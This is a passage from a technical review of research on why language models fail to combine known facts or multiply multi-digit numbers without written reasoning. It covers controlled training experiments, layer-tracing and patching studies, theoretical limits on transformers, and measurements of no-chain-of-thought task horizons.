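Experiments that control all of a model's training suggest an explanation. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and names one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask when a certain person's friend was born. The models range from 124 million to 774 million parameters, which is tiny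 by the standards of 2026, but the researchers know everything in their training text.

Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups, with friends and enemies always in the same group. The pre-training text contained only biographies for the held-out group, but for the exposed group it could also include sentences that state a two-hop fact. Some of these sentences leave out the bridge, as in "Zinedine's closest friend was born in June", and others name it, as in "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in June". They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on questions about everyone else.

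With no added sentences, the model answered 97% of single-hop questions about the held-out group and 1% of two-hop questions. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions as well left that score at 1%, and making the model six times larger didn't help. The added sentences did help, but only for the people they were about:

| Two-hop sentences added to pre-training | Exposed group, two hops | Held-out group, one hop | Held-out group, two hops |
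|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge left out | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Bridge named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Both kinds, as prose and as database entries | 76% | 82% | 1% |

The model had forgotten some of the single facts about held-out people, but far too few to explain its 1% accuracy on two-hop questions. In a repeat with a more modern network design, one version of the training produced a model that recalled 99% of the single facts about this group but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions correctly. Naming the bridge may have failed because a sentence that mentions Thierry lets the model learn his birthday without using the friendship.

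Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts only about people who already appeared in combined facts in its training data. The 76% may not strictly reflect composition, because the added sentences were about the same people as the test questions, and the model may have memorised some of the joint answers during pre-training. The model also got only 1% or 2% of three-hop questions right under every kind of training, even for the exposed group, so it hadn't learned a general method for following a chain of relations.

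Balesni and colleagues' result with Scala seems to contradict this conclusion, since Llama's training had never included Nadia Hassan-Virtanen in any combination. The bridge may explain the difference. In the biographies, the friend of a held-out person is also held out, so training never used that friend's birthday as the second half of a combination. Scala is real, and pre-training text has probably used facts about it in many combinations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in small models trained on meaningless symbols. The models could combine an unfamiliar first hop with a familiar second one but failed when the second hop had never been part of a trained combination. This explanation would also fit the good results with countries in SOCRATES.

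If this is right, GPT-4o's 0% score on invented couples doesn't predict how it would do on the Imagine question, because the facts about Lennon and Ono have been used in far more varied ways. It also means that a model may combine well-known facts easily but fail to combine facts it has just learned from a company's internal documents. However, nobody has run such a tightly controlled experiment on a model close to the size of GPT-4o. Karmim and colleagues also note that ordinary long documents, which often mention related facts side by side, might have the same effect as their added sentences.

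### Newer models

Some newer models can also benefit from text that contains no information. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes tests in which a model must answer a mathematics problem immediately after reading a meaningless string such as "1 2 3". Processing the extra tokens lets the network do more computation before it answers. Such filler did not help models released before 2024, but it raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on a set of relatively easy competition problems. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

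These were mathematics problems, so the results don't show how much filler helps a model join facts. But they do show that "without written reasoning" is a less precise condition than it sounds, because a model asked for an immediate answer may score differently when the question is stated five times instead of once.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), where "CoT" means chain of thought, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tried to compare a wide range of tasks by how long a person would need to do them with pencil, paper and a calculator. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, puzzles and other subjects, without letting them reason in writing. The time a person would need for each question came either from human trials or from another language model's estimate. The researchers then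 fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to these times and found the task length at which the rate falls to 50%.

This time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Across the 14 models, it doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. Horizons for software tasks on which models may reason in writing have doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they think accounts for most of the gains since GPT-4.

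The time a person needs to answer a question is an imprecise measure of composition, because three minutes might go to a crossword clue that needs one obscure word or to a sum with twelve easy steps. Ward and colleagues also use a scale that comes closer to counting steps, which is the length of the shortest written reasoning with which OpenAI's o3-mini answered each question correctly. GPT-5.5 could answer questions without written reasoning when o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens for them. But neither scale includes a test of the individual parts, so a failure may mean that the model lacked a fact or a skill, and some of the questions require only recall.

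A follow-up from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, ran most of the same benchmarks on OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any question. The improvement over GPT-5.5 was large on some tasks and small on others:

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
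| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne (what a character falsely believes) | 59% | 99% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The lookup task comes closest to the questions in SOCRATES, and Astra made no mistakes on it at any length up to ten hops. However, the post doesn't describe the items, and "lookup" may mean that the prompt supplies the facts, as in Sinha and colleagues' running sum. If so, a perfect score would show that Astra can follow ten links given in the prompt, but not that it can recall ten facts one after another.

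Part of the improvement may also come from the prompt. Astra was told not to plan or check and to put the answer first, while the earlier models received different instructions. According to the post, Astra's instructions helped. They probably can't account for a rise from 44% to 100%, but they could contribute to the smaller differences.

Astra's time horizon is hard to state as a single number because the model scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves too few hard questions to determine the curve. Fitting the curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on which Astra is assumed to score zero, lowers it to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that are too easy gives 9 minutes. The post's final estimate is 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The figure for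 GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to an hour. The two ranges overlap, so the scores on individual tasks are better evidence of progress than the horizons.

Horizons vary even more between individual benchmarks. On the 16 benchmarks that allow a usable estimate, Astra's horizon ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage in another model's actions. The median is only two or three minutes, partly because the estimate excludes the tasks on which Astra did best. The effect of filler also varied by task. Five hundred filler tokens raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points, but ten filler tokens lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic reasoning by 14 points. Astra already scored 100% on the lookup task, so filler couldn't raise its score there.

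A single figure for the gap would therefore be misleading, even for one model. By the conditional formula, GPT-4o has a gap of about 15% for facts joined by a country and 94% for facts joined by a year. For invented facts that it learned separately, the gap is close to 100%. To measure how far Astra has closed the gap, a tester would have to give it the same kinds of facts as GPT-4o and check that it knows each one, because the 100% score on the lookup task doesn't show this.

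## Why known facts fail to combine inside the model

To answer the "Imagine" question in a single pass, a network has to identify John Lennon from the song early enough for the remaining layers to look up his wife. It can fail because it identifies Lennon too late, or because the later layers don't hold the fact about his wife. Either problem may arise because training never required the model to use the two facts together. Researchers have tested these explanations by reading and altering the numbers inside models, and by training small models on invented facts.

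### Tracing the question through the layers

At each token, every layer passes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, to the next layer. To find the layer at which the hidden state at the word "Imagine" begins to represent John Lennon, Biran and colleagues copied the state from one layer and pasted it into a second run of the model. The prompt for that run describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x". The pasted state replaces the placeholder's own, and the model then describes whatever the pasted state represents. If any of three attempts named Lennon, they counted him, the bridge entity, as present at that layer.

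They did this for six open models, comparing two-hop questions that each model answered correctly with questions that it failed despite knowing both hops. In the successes, the bridge entity usually appeared in the early layers. Information then moved from "Imagine" to the last word of the prompt, "is", mostly in the middle layers. (To check this, they blocked attention between the two words across seven layers at a time and watched for a change in the answer.) Yoko Ono appeared at the last word after that. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the order was different when the model failed:

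| Average layer in Llama 3 8B | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity appears at the end of the first hop | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information from there reaches the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Correct final answer appears at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In the failures, information left "Imagine" about four layers before Lennon appeared there, so the last word may have received something less useful than his name. But this gap compares averages over partly different questions, because the method found the bridge entity in only 46% of cases. Llama 2 13B doesn't fit the pattern, since its bridge entities appeared slightly earlier in failures (layer 7.4) than in successes (7.7). In 40% of Llama 3 8B's failures, the correct answer appeared at the last word, but the model still gave a different answer.

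If the later layers can't look up Lennon's wife, moving the model's representation of Lennon back to layers that can should help. Biran and colleagues recorded a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted that state at the same word in an earlier layer. The model then processed it from there, in effect with extra layers. This "back-patching" produced the correct answer in 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and on whether they patched "Imagine" or the last word. Patching the last word worked at least slightly better in all four Llama models, which suggests that the second lookup fails more often than the first.

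However, Biran and colleagues counted a failure as fixed if any combination of a later and an earlier layer fixed it. A network with 32 layers has 496 such combinations and one with 80 layers has 3,160, so some may have worked just by disrupting a wrong answer. The success rates are therefore an upper limit on what anyone could achieve by choosing the layers in advance. They don't offer back-patching as a practical remedy, and expect a chain of thought to work far better.

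### Storing a fact twice

Back-patching should work especially well if the model stores facts about spouses only in its early layers. Such a model can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" because the name is in the text from the start. In the "Imagine" question, the model has to work out the name first, and by then the computation has passed those layers. It would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer.

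*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) looked for a second copy of each fact by measuring how much small models can memorise. Earlier work had found a limit of about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. If a model must learn every fact twice to answer joined questions, it should use up this capacity twice as fast.

The researchers, who work at the AI research group EleutherAI, invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people for each dataset. Every person had 17 relations to other people, such as a mother and a boss, and four properties, such as a city of birth. Picking out one of N people takes log₂ N bits, so one copy of R relations for everyone takes N × R × log₂ N bits. A separate answer to every two-hop question takes N × R² × log₂ N. For 1,000 people, counting only the 17 relations, the possible ways of storing the facts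 compare as follows:

| What the model stores | Bits | Joined questions it should be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million | Only those in the training data |
| Two copies of each fact, one for each hop | 340,000 | New ones, if each fact has already served in the same position in another two-hop question |
| One copy that it can use twice | 170,000 | Any for which it knows both facts |

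The models had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters. Their capacity best fitted the two-copy scheme when they answered without written reasoning, but came close to what one copy would allow when they used a chain of thought. This makes sense because once the mother's name is written down, the next pass can reuse the same stored facts.

The capacity measurements alone aren't conclusive. The models held only about 1.6 bits per parameter even on single-hop questions, and, as Johnston and colleagues point out, the test relies on both the assumed limit and the assumed storage scheme. Their tests on unseen questions are stronger evidence. The training data included every fact as a single-hop question but left some out of the two-hop questions. A model might learn who Bob's mother is, for example, without seeing a two-hop question that begins with her. Without written reasoning, the models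 did no better than guessing on two-hop questions that used the omitted facts. They did generalise to new two-hop questions when both facts had appeared in the same positions in others, as the two-copy scheme predicts.

A chain of thought helped less reliably than would be expected if the model stored a single reusable copy of each fact. With it, models always succeeded when training had never used a particular fact as the second hop, but always failed when training had never put a particular person in the first position. With other omissions, the results varied between training runs.

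A model can also fail to learn composition even when it has the capacity. Johnston and colleagues trained small models on data in which each person had only four relations. The models memorised the two-hop answers individually and never learned to combine facts. The researchers think that memorising reduced the training error fastest at first and soon filled the models' capacity. Learning the single facts would then have meant forgetting some of the memorised answers, so training never reached the better solution of combining facts.

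### Facts that training never combined

Karmim and colleagues also found that knowing a fact isn't enough to make it available for composition. In their experiment with 100,000 invented people, the model could recall facts about the held-out group but scored 1% or 2% on two-hop questions about them. They then repeated the calculation using only the questions for which the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly. These are the shares of joined questions it got right:

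| What the researchers added to the biographies | Exposed people used in fine-tuning | Other exposed people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as database entries | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-hop sentences, bridge left out | 77% | 49% | 0% |
| Two-hop sentences, bridge named | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-hop database entries, bridge left out | 92% | 51% | 0% |
| Two-hop database entries, bridge named | 0% | 0% | 0% |
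| Both kinds of two-hop database entry | 81% | 50% | 0% |
| Both kinds of two-hop sentence | 79% | 44% | 0% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and database entries | 81% | 60% | 0% |
| All formats | 93% | 51% | 0% |

The conditional formula gives a gap of 100% for held-out people under every kind of training. Missing single facts can't explain this gap. A general lack of layers can't explain it either, because the same network answers many questions of the same form about exposed people. The facts themselves, or the way the model stores them, must differ between the two groups.

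The middle column is harder to interpret. With both kinds of sentence and database entry, the model answered 76% of all joined questions about these people correctly, but only 60% of those where it got both single facts right. If the two figures describe the same set of questions, it must have done better than 76% where it got at least one single fact wrong. A model that worked out each answer from the single facts would do better where it got both right. This model may instead have learned some answers to joined questions directly from the added text.

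The figures may not be comparable, though. One of the paper's tables gives a single-hop accuracy of 99% for this kind of training, while another shows the model naming friends and enemies correctly only 60% of the time. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text taught the model associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

### Answers that skip the bridge

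If a model has learned a direct association, its hidden states should lead from the question to the answer without representing any intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested for this in 18 tasks. Some require recalling facts, such as the birth year of a film's director or a song's singer. Given "Heartbreak Hotel", for example, the model should answer 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born. Other tasks require translating the opposite of a word into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompts contain no instructions, only ten worked examples from which the model has to infer the task.

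To read the hidden states, they used the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens also applies this conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there. Because the method shows only single tokens, they looked for the first token of each intermediate answer's name. They gave it a value of 1 if it ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. They used the highest value in any layer to measure how clearly the model represented the intermediate answer.

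In Llama 3 3B, the English opposite of a word typically appeared before its Spanish translation. In the film task, the year appeared with almost no sign of the director. Across all tasks, 82% of the correctly answered examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on the measure, so most seem to follow one of two routes.

The route depended strongly on how the model represents its inputs and outputs. A model has a list of numbers for each token it can read and another for each token it can write. For some tasks, adding the same list of numbers to every input's list gives something close to the correct output's list. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the sign of an intermediate answer. The fit accounts for about 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results. The relationship was weaker with a different method of reading the hidden states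 (r² = 0.30).

The model sometimes used its intermediate answers to produce the final one. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a hidden state from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of one word into German, and inserted it into a run in which the model was translating the opposite of a different word into Spanish. The original Spanish answer became much less likely, and the Spanish word for the first word's opposite became more likely. The inserted state must therefore have contained the English opposite in a form the model could use. Swapping states between the arithmetic tasks mostly made the other run's final answer more likely, so those states may have contained a finished result instead.

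Llama 3 3B often represented the intermediate answer even when it failed the joined question, and accuracy was only slightly higher on tasks with clearer intermediate answers. In many failures, then, the model apparently completed the first step and went wrong afterwards.

The formulas for the gap count a correct answer by the direct route as a success, but such an answer is little evidence that the model could combine two facts it has never seen together. If a developer corrected the model's record of who directed a film, a model that composes the facts should give the new director's year of birth, while one that relies on a direct association might keep giving the previous director's. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to generalise better, but they didn't test this.

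Failure to find the bridge entity is also weak evidence that a model took the direct route. Johnston and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find it in their models' hidden states. In models that could combine facts in new ways, the classifiers recovered it hardly better than another person connected to the first, and no better than in models that had only memorised answers. A model can therefore combine facts in a form that the available tools can't read. Success with invented facts is better evidence of composition, but failure with them leaves open whether the model answers familiar questions by composition or by association.

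### What the mathematics rules out

Some researchers have proved that certain networks cannot compose functions, no matter how they are trained. A function here is any rule that gives one answer for each input, such as a list of people's mothers or a list of people's professions. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered a prompt that contains both lists in full and then asks for the profession of John's mother. (The transformer is the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models.)

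The proof uses an example with three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send a message to Xavier, but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the one who matters, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits if there are n people and n possible professions. A single attention layer has the same limitation, because it collects information from all parts of the prompt at once. The list of professions in the prompt can contribute at most H(d + 1)p bits, where H is the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations that run in parallel), d is how many numbers each head produces, and p is the number of bits used for each number.

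If H(d + 1)p is smaller than n log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong. If R is the difference between the two, the probability of an error on randomly chosen lists is at least R / (3n log₂ n). For example, a layer with 32 heads (H), 128 numbers per head (d) and 16 bits per number (p) can pass on about 66,000 bits, so errors become unavoidable above roughly 5,300 people. At 10,000 people, the layer must fail at least about 17% of the time.

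This theorem doesn't explain why a model fails the Imagine question. It covers a single layer, which must read arbitrary lists from a long prompt. The models in Biran and colleagues' study have at least 32 layers and recall the facts from their weights. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper networks have a similar weakness, but their result for any number of layers depends on a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about how much memory certain computations need.

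*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for deeper networks without relying on an unproven conjecture. In its task, the model must apply L functions given in the prompt, each to the result of the one before. As prompts get longer, a network with L layers can keep doing this only if the size of its layers grows as a power of the prompt's length. With one more layer, a far smaller network is enough, so adding a layer can increase a network's size much less than widening its existing layers.

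But the theorem puts no practical limit on existing models. It rules out a network of L layers only when H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the number of tokens in the prompt. For two layers and a million tokens, that bound is about 1.06, and H × d × p is larger than this in any real model.

Chen and colleagues show that even a one-layer network can solve their task if it writes down L intermediate results in a chain of thought. But Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs far more written tokens for a long series of compositions.

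Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Deep Learning*, prove a similar limit for one-layer state-space models, an alternative to transformers that compresses what it has read into a summary of fixed size. To apply the same function repeatedly, such a model must write out a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to √(n log n) / (dp), where n is the number of possible inputs, d is the size of the summary and p is again the number of bits per number. They only conjecture that deeper versions would still fail at repeated composition without written steps. They also argue that their analysis effectively covers transformers, but these proofs apply only to the one-layer state-space design.

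### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations based on timing, storage and training are compatible. Training on combined facts could create a second copy of those facts in the later layers, and the bridge entity would still have to appear before the network reaches that copy. Johnston and colleagues' results on unseen questions support the link between training and storage, since the network could not combine facts that had appeared only in single-hop questions.

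Back-patching can't show whether a failure comes from timing or storage, because it both gives the network more layers and returns the hidden state to the layers where the facts may be stored. A more specific test would take a hidden state that clearly represents John Lennon from an ordinary single-hop prompt and insert it at the last word of the Imagine question, at about the layer where it normally arrives. If the model then answered "Yoko Ono", the problem would have been a late or weak first hop. If it still failed, the later layers probably can't look up the second fact. Back-patching would also be a useful test on Karmim and colleagues' held-out people. If their birthdays are stored in the early layers, sending the friend's hidden state back there should recover some of the answers.

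Results conflict on whether both facts need special training. In Johnston and colleagues' models, both the first and second hops had to have appeared in the right position during training. But in Balesni and colleagues' test with Scala, Llama could combine a new first hop with a familiar second one. *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also found, according to Karmim and colleagues, that for models trained on symbolic tokens, the second hop must have appeared in two-hop questions during training. The last two results would make sense if ordinary training puts facts in the early layers, where a first hop can use them, and only the second hop needs another copy. Johnston and colleagues' networks were tiny and mostly had four layers, so they may have stored facts differently from larger models.

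Success with a chain of thought shows that the model has the facts, but it doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because writing "John Lennon" makes the name available in time, lets the model use its only copy of the next fact, and turns an unfamiliar combination into an ordinary single-hop question. Better evidence comes from failures in which the bridge entity is already present, and from the Llama models' slightly better response to back-patching at the last word. Both suggest that the second lookup is the more common problem, at least in models released up to 2024.

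## Multi-digit multiplication as a test case

Multi-digit multiplication is a good way to test whether a language model has learned a procedure or only some of its results. Anyone who can multiply single digits, add, and carry can do every step needed to multiply numbers of any length, so missing knowledge is rarely the problem. A tester can also make the problem longer one digit at a time and check every intermediate value.

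### Working out 904 × 74

Long multiplication takes 904 times each digit of 74, starting from the right:

| Multiply by | Calculation | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 × 0 = 0, plus 1 makes 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 × 0 = 0, plus 2 makes 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 × 9 = 63 | 3 | 6 |

The last carry in each row becomes that row's leading digit, so the rows are 3,616 and 6,328. The 7 stands for 70, so the second row moves one place to the left and becomes 63,280. Adding the rows gives 66,896. The multiplication takes six single-digit products and produces four nonzero carries, two of which are added to the next product. The final sum needs three more additions (1 + 8, 6 + 2 and 3 + 3), none of which produces a carry. Multiplying two three-digit numbers would take nine products, and two five-digit numbers would take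 25.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a procedure as a computation graph, a diagram in which each node is a value and each arrow leads from a value to another computed from it. The graph for 904 × 74 starts with five nodes, one for each input digit. Arrows lead from pairs of digits, one from each number, to their six products. From the product of 4 and 4, which is 16, one arrow leads to the digit 6 and another to the carry 1, which is added to the next product, 0. The digits of the two rows form 3,616 and 6,328, and arrows lead from both rows to the final result, 66,896.

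The depth of a graph is the number of arrows on the longest path from an input to the answer. Here it is seven, if the final addition counts as one operation. One such path goes from 4 to 16, then to the carry 1, the sum 1, the carry 0, 36, 3,616 and 66,896. Width is meant to measure how many values the procedure must track in parallel. Dziri and colleagues define it as the most common shortest distance from an input to a node. Read literally, that gives a distance, so they presumably mean the number of nodes at that distance. The width here is eight, because eight of the 26 nodes are two arrows from an input, more than at any other distance.

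The depth and width of the computation graph depend on the procedure used to multiply. Adding up all the hundreds, then all the thousands, gives the same answer but a different graph.

### Trained sizes and larger ones

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested how well the leading models multiplied numbers of up to five digits. For two three-digit numbers, GPT-4 got 59% of answers right and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Giving GPT-4 worked examples improved its accuracy at most sizes, but it still declined with larger numbers.

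To test whether the models had seen too few multiplication problems, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on almost every problem up to three-by-three and four-by-two digits, holding back a tenth of the roughly 1.8 million problems for testing. GPT-3 solved nearly all the held-back problems, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The researchers also trained it to write out steps much like those in the table above, using problems of up to three-by-two digits. It was again almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones.

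Two further experiments ruled out simple remedies. Much longer training, up to 60 passes through the data, didn't improve results on larger numbers. GPT-3's tokens can contain several digits each, but that wasn't the only cause of the trouble. Dziri and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch with one token per digit, on about 90 million problems of up to four-by-four digits, and it still couldn't solve three-by-three problems. They didn't try adding larger problem sizes to GPT-3's training. Covering every problem up to five-by-five digits would have taken about 9.1 billion examples, at an estimated cost of $12 million without written steps and $700 million with them.

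### Errors in the working

When a model writes out its steps, a tester can compare them with the correct graph. Suppose a model writes 4 × 4 = 14. Dziri and colleagues call this a local error, because the inputs are right and the calculation is wrong. If the model then calculates correctly from that wrong value, the first row becomes 3,614 and the total 66,894, which are both propagation errors. A model might also write 3,614 and 63,280 but give the total as 66,896. This is a restoration error, because the value is right but doesn't follow from its inputs.

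For both GPT-4 and the fine-tuned GPT-3, nearly all nodes close to the inputs were correct, but the share of correct nodes fell towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could do single steps but failed to plan and combine them.

A simpler explanation is that the model combines steps well but occasionally gets one wrong, which could also produce more propagation errors than local ones. If it gets one early step wrong and follows the rest of the procedure correctly, it makes one local error and then a propagation error at every node that depends on that step, as in Sinha and colleagues' running sum.

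The restoration errors are more puzzling. Dziri and colleagues found at least one mistake in the working for 82.3% of correct answers to four-by-two-digit problems, a size not used in training. They suspect that the models had seen many of these products during pre-training, though not the intermediate steps. But there are 810,000 problems of this size, and the researchers didn't check how many appear in the pre-training text. The models may instead have computed part of the answer without writing it down, since their written steps needn't reflect how they reached the answer.

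It is also unclear how common such cases were. The percentage covers only correct answers, which must have been rare if the fine-tuned model failed at sizes it hadn't trained on. The scoring also counted any value that didn't appear in the expected graph as wrong, so it might have marked a valid step from a different procedure as an error.

### Do models match patterns?

Dziri and colleagues propose that language models solve such tasks by recognising pieces of computation from their training and joining them, without learning the general rules. For example, a model trained on the working for 904 × 14 could reuse the step 904 × 4 = 3,616 when computing 904 × 74. This works when the pieces were in the training data, but larger numbers need pieces that were not.

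Some digits of a product can be found with little of the multiplication procedure. The last digit of 904 × 74 must be 6, because 4 × 4 = 16. The leading digits, 9 and 7, suggest that the answer begins with a 6 or a digit close to it. Dziri and colleagues measure how much knowing some input digits X reduces uncertainty about an output digit Y, using the formula (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y), where H is entropy. When two three-digit numbers are multiplied, knowing their last digits removes all the uncertainty about the last digit of the product, and knowing their first digits removes 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. The same pairs remove only about 10% of the uncertainty about the second digit from either end. As these results would lead one to expect, the models often got the outer digits right when the full answer was wrong.

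The main evidence for pattern matching comes from comparing test problems with the training data. For each value in a worked solution, the researchers counted how often that exact value, together with everything that led to it, appeared in training. These combinations appeared much more often for problems the model solved correctly than for problems it got wrong.

A correlation like this can't show that the familiar pieces caused the success. Common pieces may also be easier, for instance because they involve fewer steps. A model that had imperfectly learned the real procedure would probably also do better at steps it had practised more often.

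The comparison may even produce the correlation by itself. According to the formal definition, Dziri and colleagues looked up the steps that the model had written, including its mistakes. Training contained only correct working, so a step like 4 × 4 = 14 could never match, and neither could anything computed from it. Wrong answers would then score lower on overlap however the model had learned to multiply. (Elsewhere the paper describes the pieces as those needed to solve the problem, which would avoid this flaw.)

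Changing the training data would be a better test. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained without any examples of a particular piece should fail on problems that need it but still solve equally difficult problems that don't. Writing familiar problems in an unfamiliar notation should also lower accuracy. *Faith and Fate* includes neither experiment, but later work is relevant to both predictions.

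*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examines multiplication in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The small models were clearly more accurate on problems that appear in a text corpus, as would be expected if they were matching patterns. The larger models made more regular mistakes, often missing the correct answer by a multiple of 10, up to 100. The paper treats these near misses as indirect evidence that larger models use something like long multiplication. But a model could make the same errors by working out the last digit from the inputs' last digits and estimating the rest, one of the shortcuts Dziri and colleagues describe.

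*Close enough?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of small Qwen3.5 models also fell steadily as problems required more carrying. Problems with no carries were the easiest, even though they are the rarest kind among longer numbers. Accuracy therefore can't depend only on how often a model has seen a type of problem.

Arithmetic in base 7 comes closer to the notation test. It uses the same procedure as ordinary arithmetic but has only seven digits, so 4 × 4 is written 22 (two sevens and two ones). In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the models solved every addition in base 10 and had the most trouble with multiplication in base 7. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, failed to solve 6% of the three-digit multiplications in base 7 and 74% of the four-digit ones. Unfamiliar notation seems to hurt performance, as predicted, but the model must have had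 some usable procedure to solve 94% of the three-digit problems. The jump in failures at four digits suggests that it couldn't carry out that procedure reliably on longer numbers.

### Why the middle digits are hard

Training on short examples can teach a model to multiply new numbers in a single attempt, so models can learn more than familiar pieces. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a small network that could do this for two four-digit numbers with one that couldn't. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, started from random weights, and trained on the same 80,800 problems. They wrote each answer directly, beginning with the ones digit.

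The network with standard training got about 81% of individual digits right but at most about 1% of whole answers. The other network, trained with implicit chain of thought, got every test answer right. Its first training examples included the written steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. The researchers then removed a few more tokens of these steps on each pass through the data, until only the question and answer were left.

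To see what the standard network was missing, it helps to do the multiplication by columns. Let a and b be the two numbers, with digits a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on from the right, and b₀, b₁ and so on. For each place k in the answer, the running sum is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The last digit of ĉₖ is the digit to write, and the rest is the next carry. For 904 × 74, this gives:

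| Place | Products in this column | Carry in | Running sum | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Tens | 0 × 4 + 4 × 7 = 28 | 1 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 9 × 4 + 0 × 7 = 36 | 2 | 38 | 8 | 3 |
| Thousands | 9 × 7 = 63 | 3 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | none | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands column has four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. The network has to combine all ten products, using digits from different places in the text, before it can write the thousands digit. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency.

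The standard network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four in between. The leftmost digit also depends on every product through the carries, so the number of products involved can't fully explain the failure. But the leading digits of the inputs are usually enough to estimate the leftmost digit, while no small group of input digits helps much in predicting a middle one. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to reduce the error. Combining only some of the required products may barely reduce the error on the middle digits, so training can make little progress on them. Bai and colleagues describe the standard network as stuck at such a point.

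Researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the standard network, the middle output digits didn't respond to all the input digits they should depend on. In the successful network they did, and a linear readout could recover the running sum from its hidden states much more accurately than from the standard network's.

The successful network divided the work between its two layers. Attention heads in the first layer each attended to a pair of digits, such as a₁ and b₁, and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. To produce each answer digit, heads in the second layer attended to the positions that held the products for that column. For the hundreds digit, these included a₂ × b₀, a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂, along with the products needed for the carry. These connections form a small computation graph.

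If the standard network fails because it never learns the running sum, training it to predict that sum should help. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer to output ĉₖ at every answer digit. They trained the network to reduce the errors in these predictions along with the usual errors in the answer. With this extra signal, the same small network reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps.

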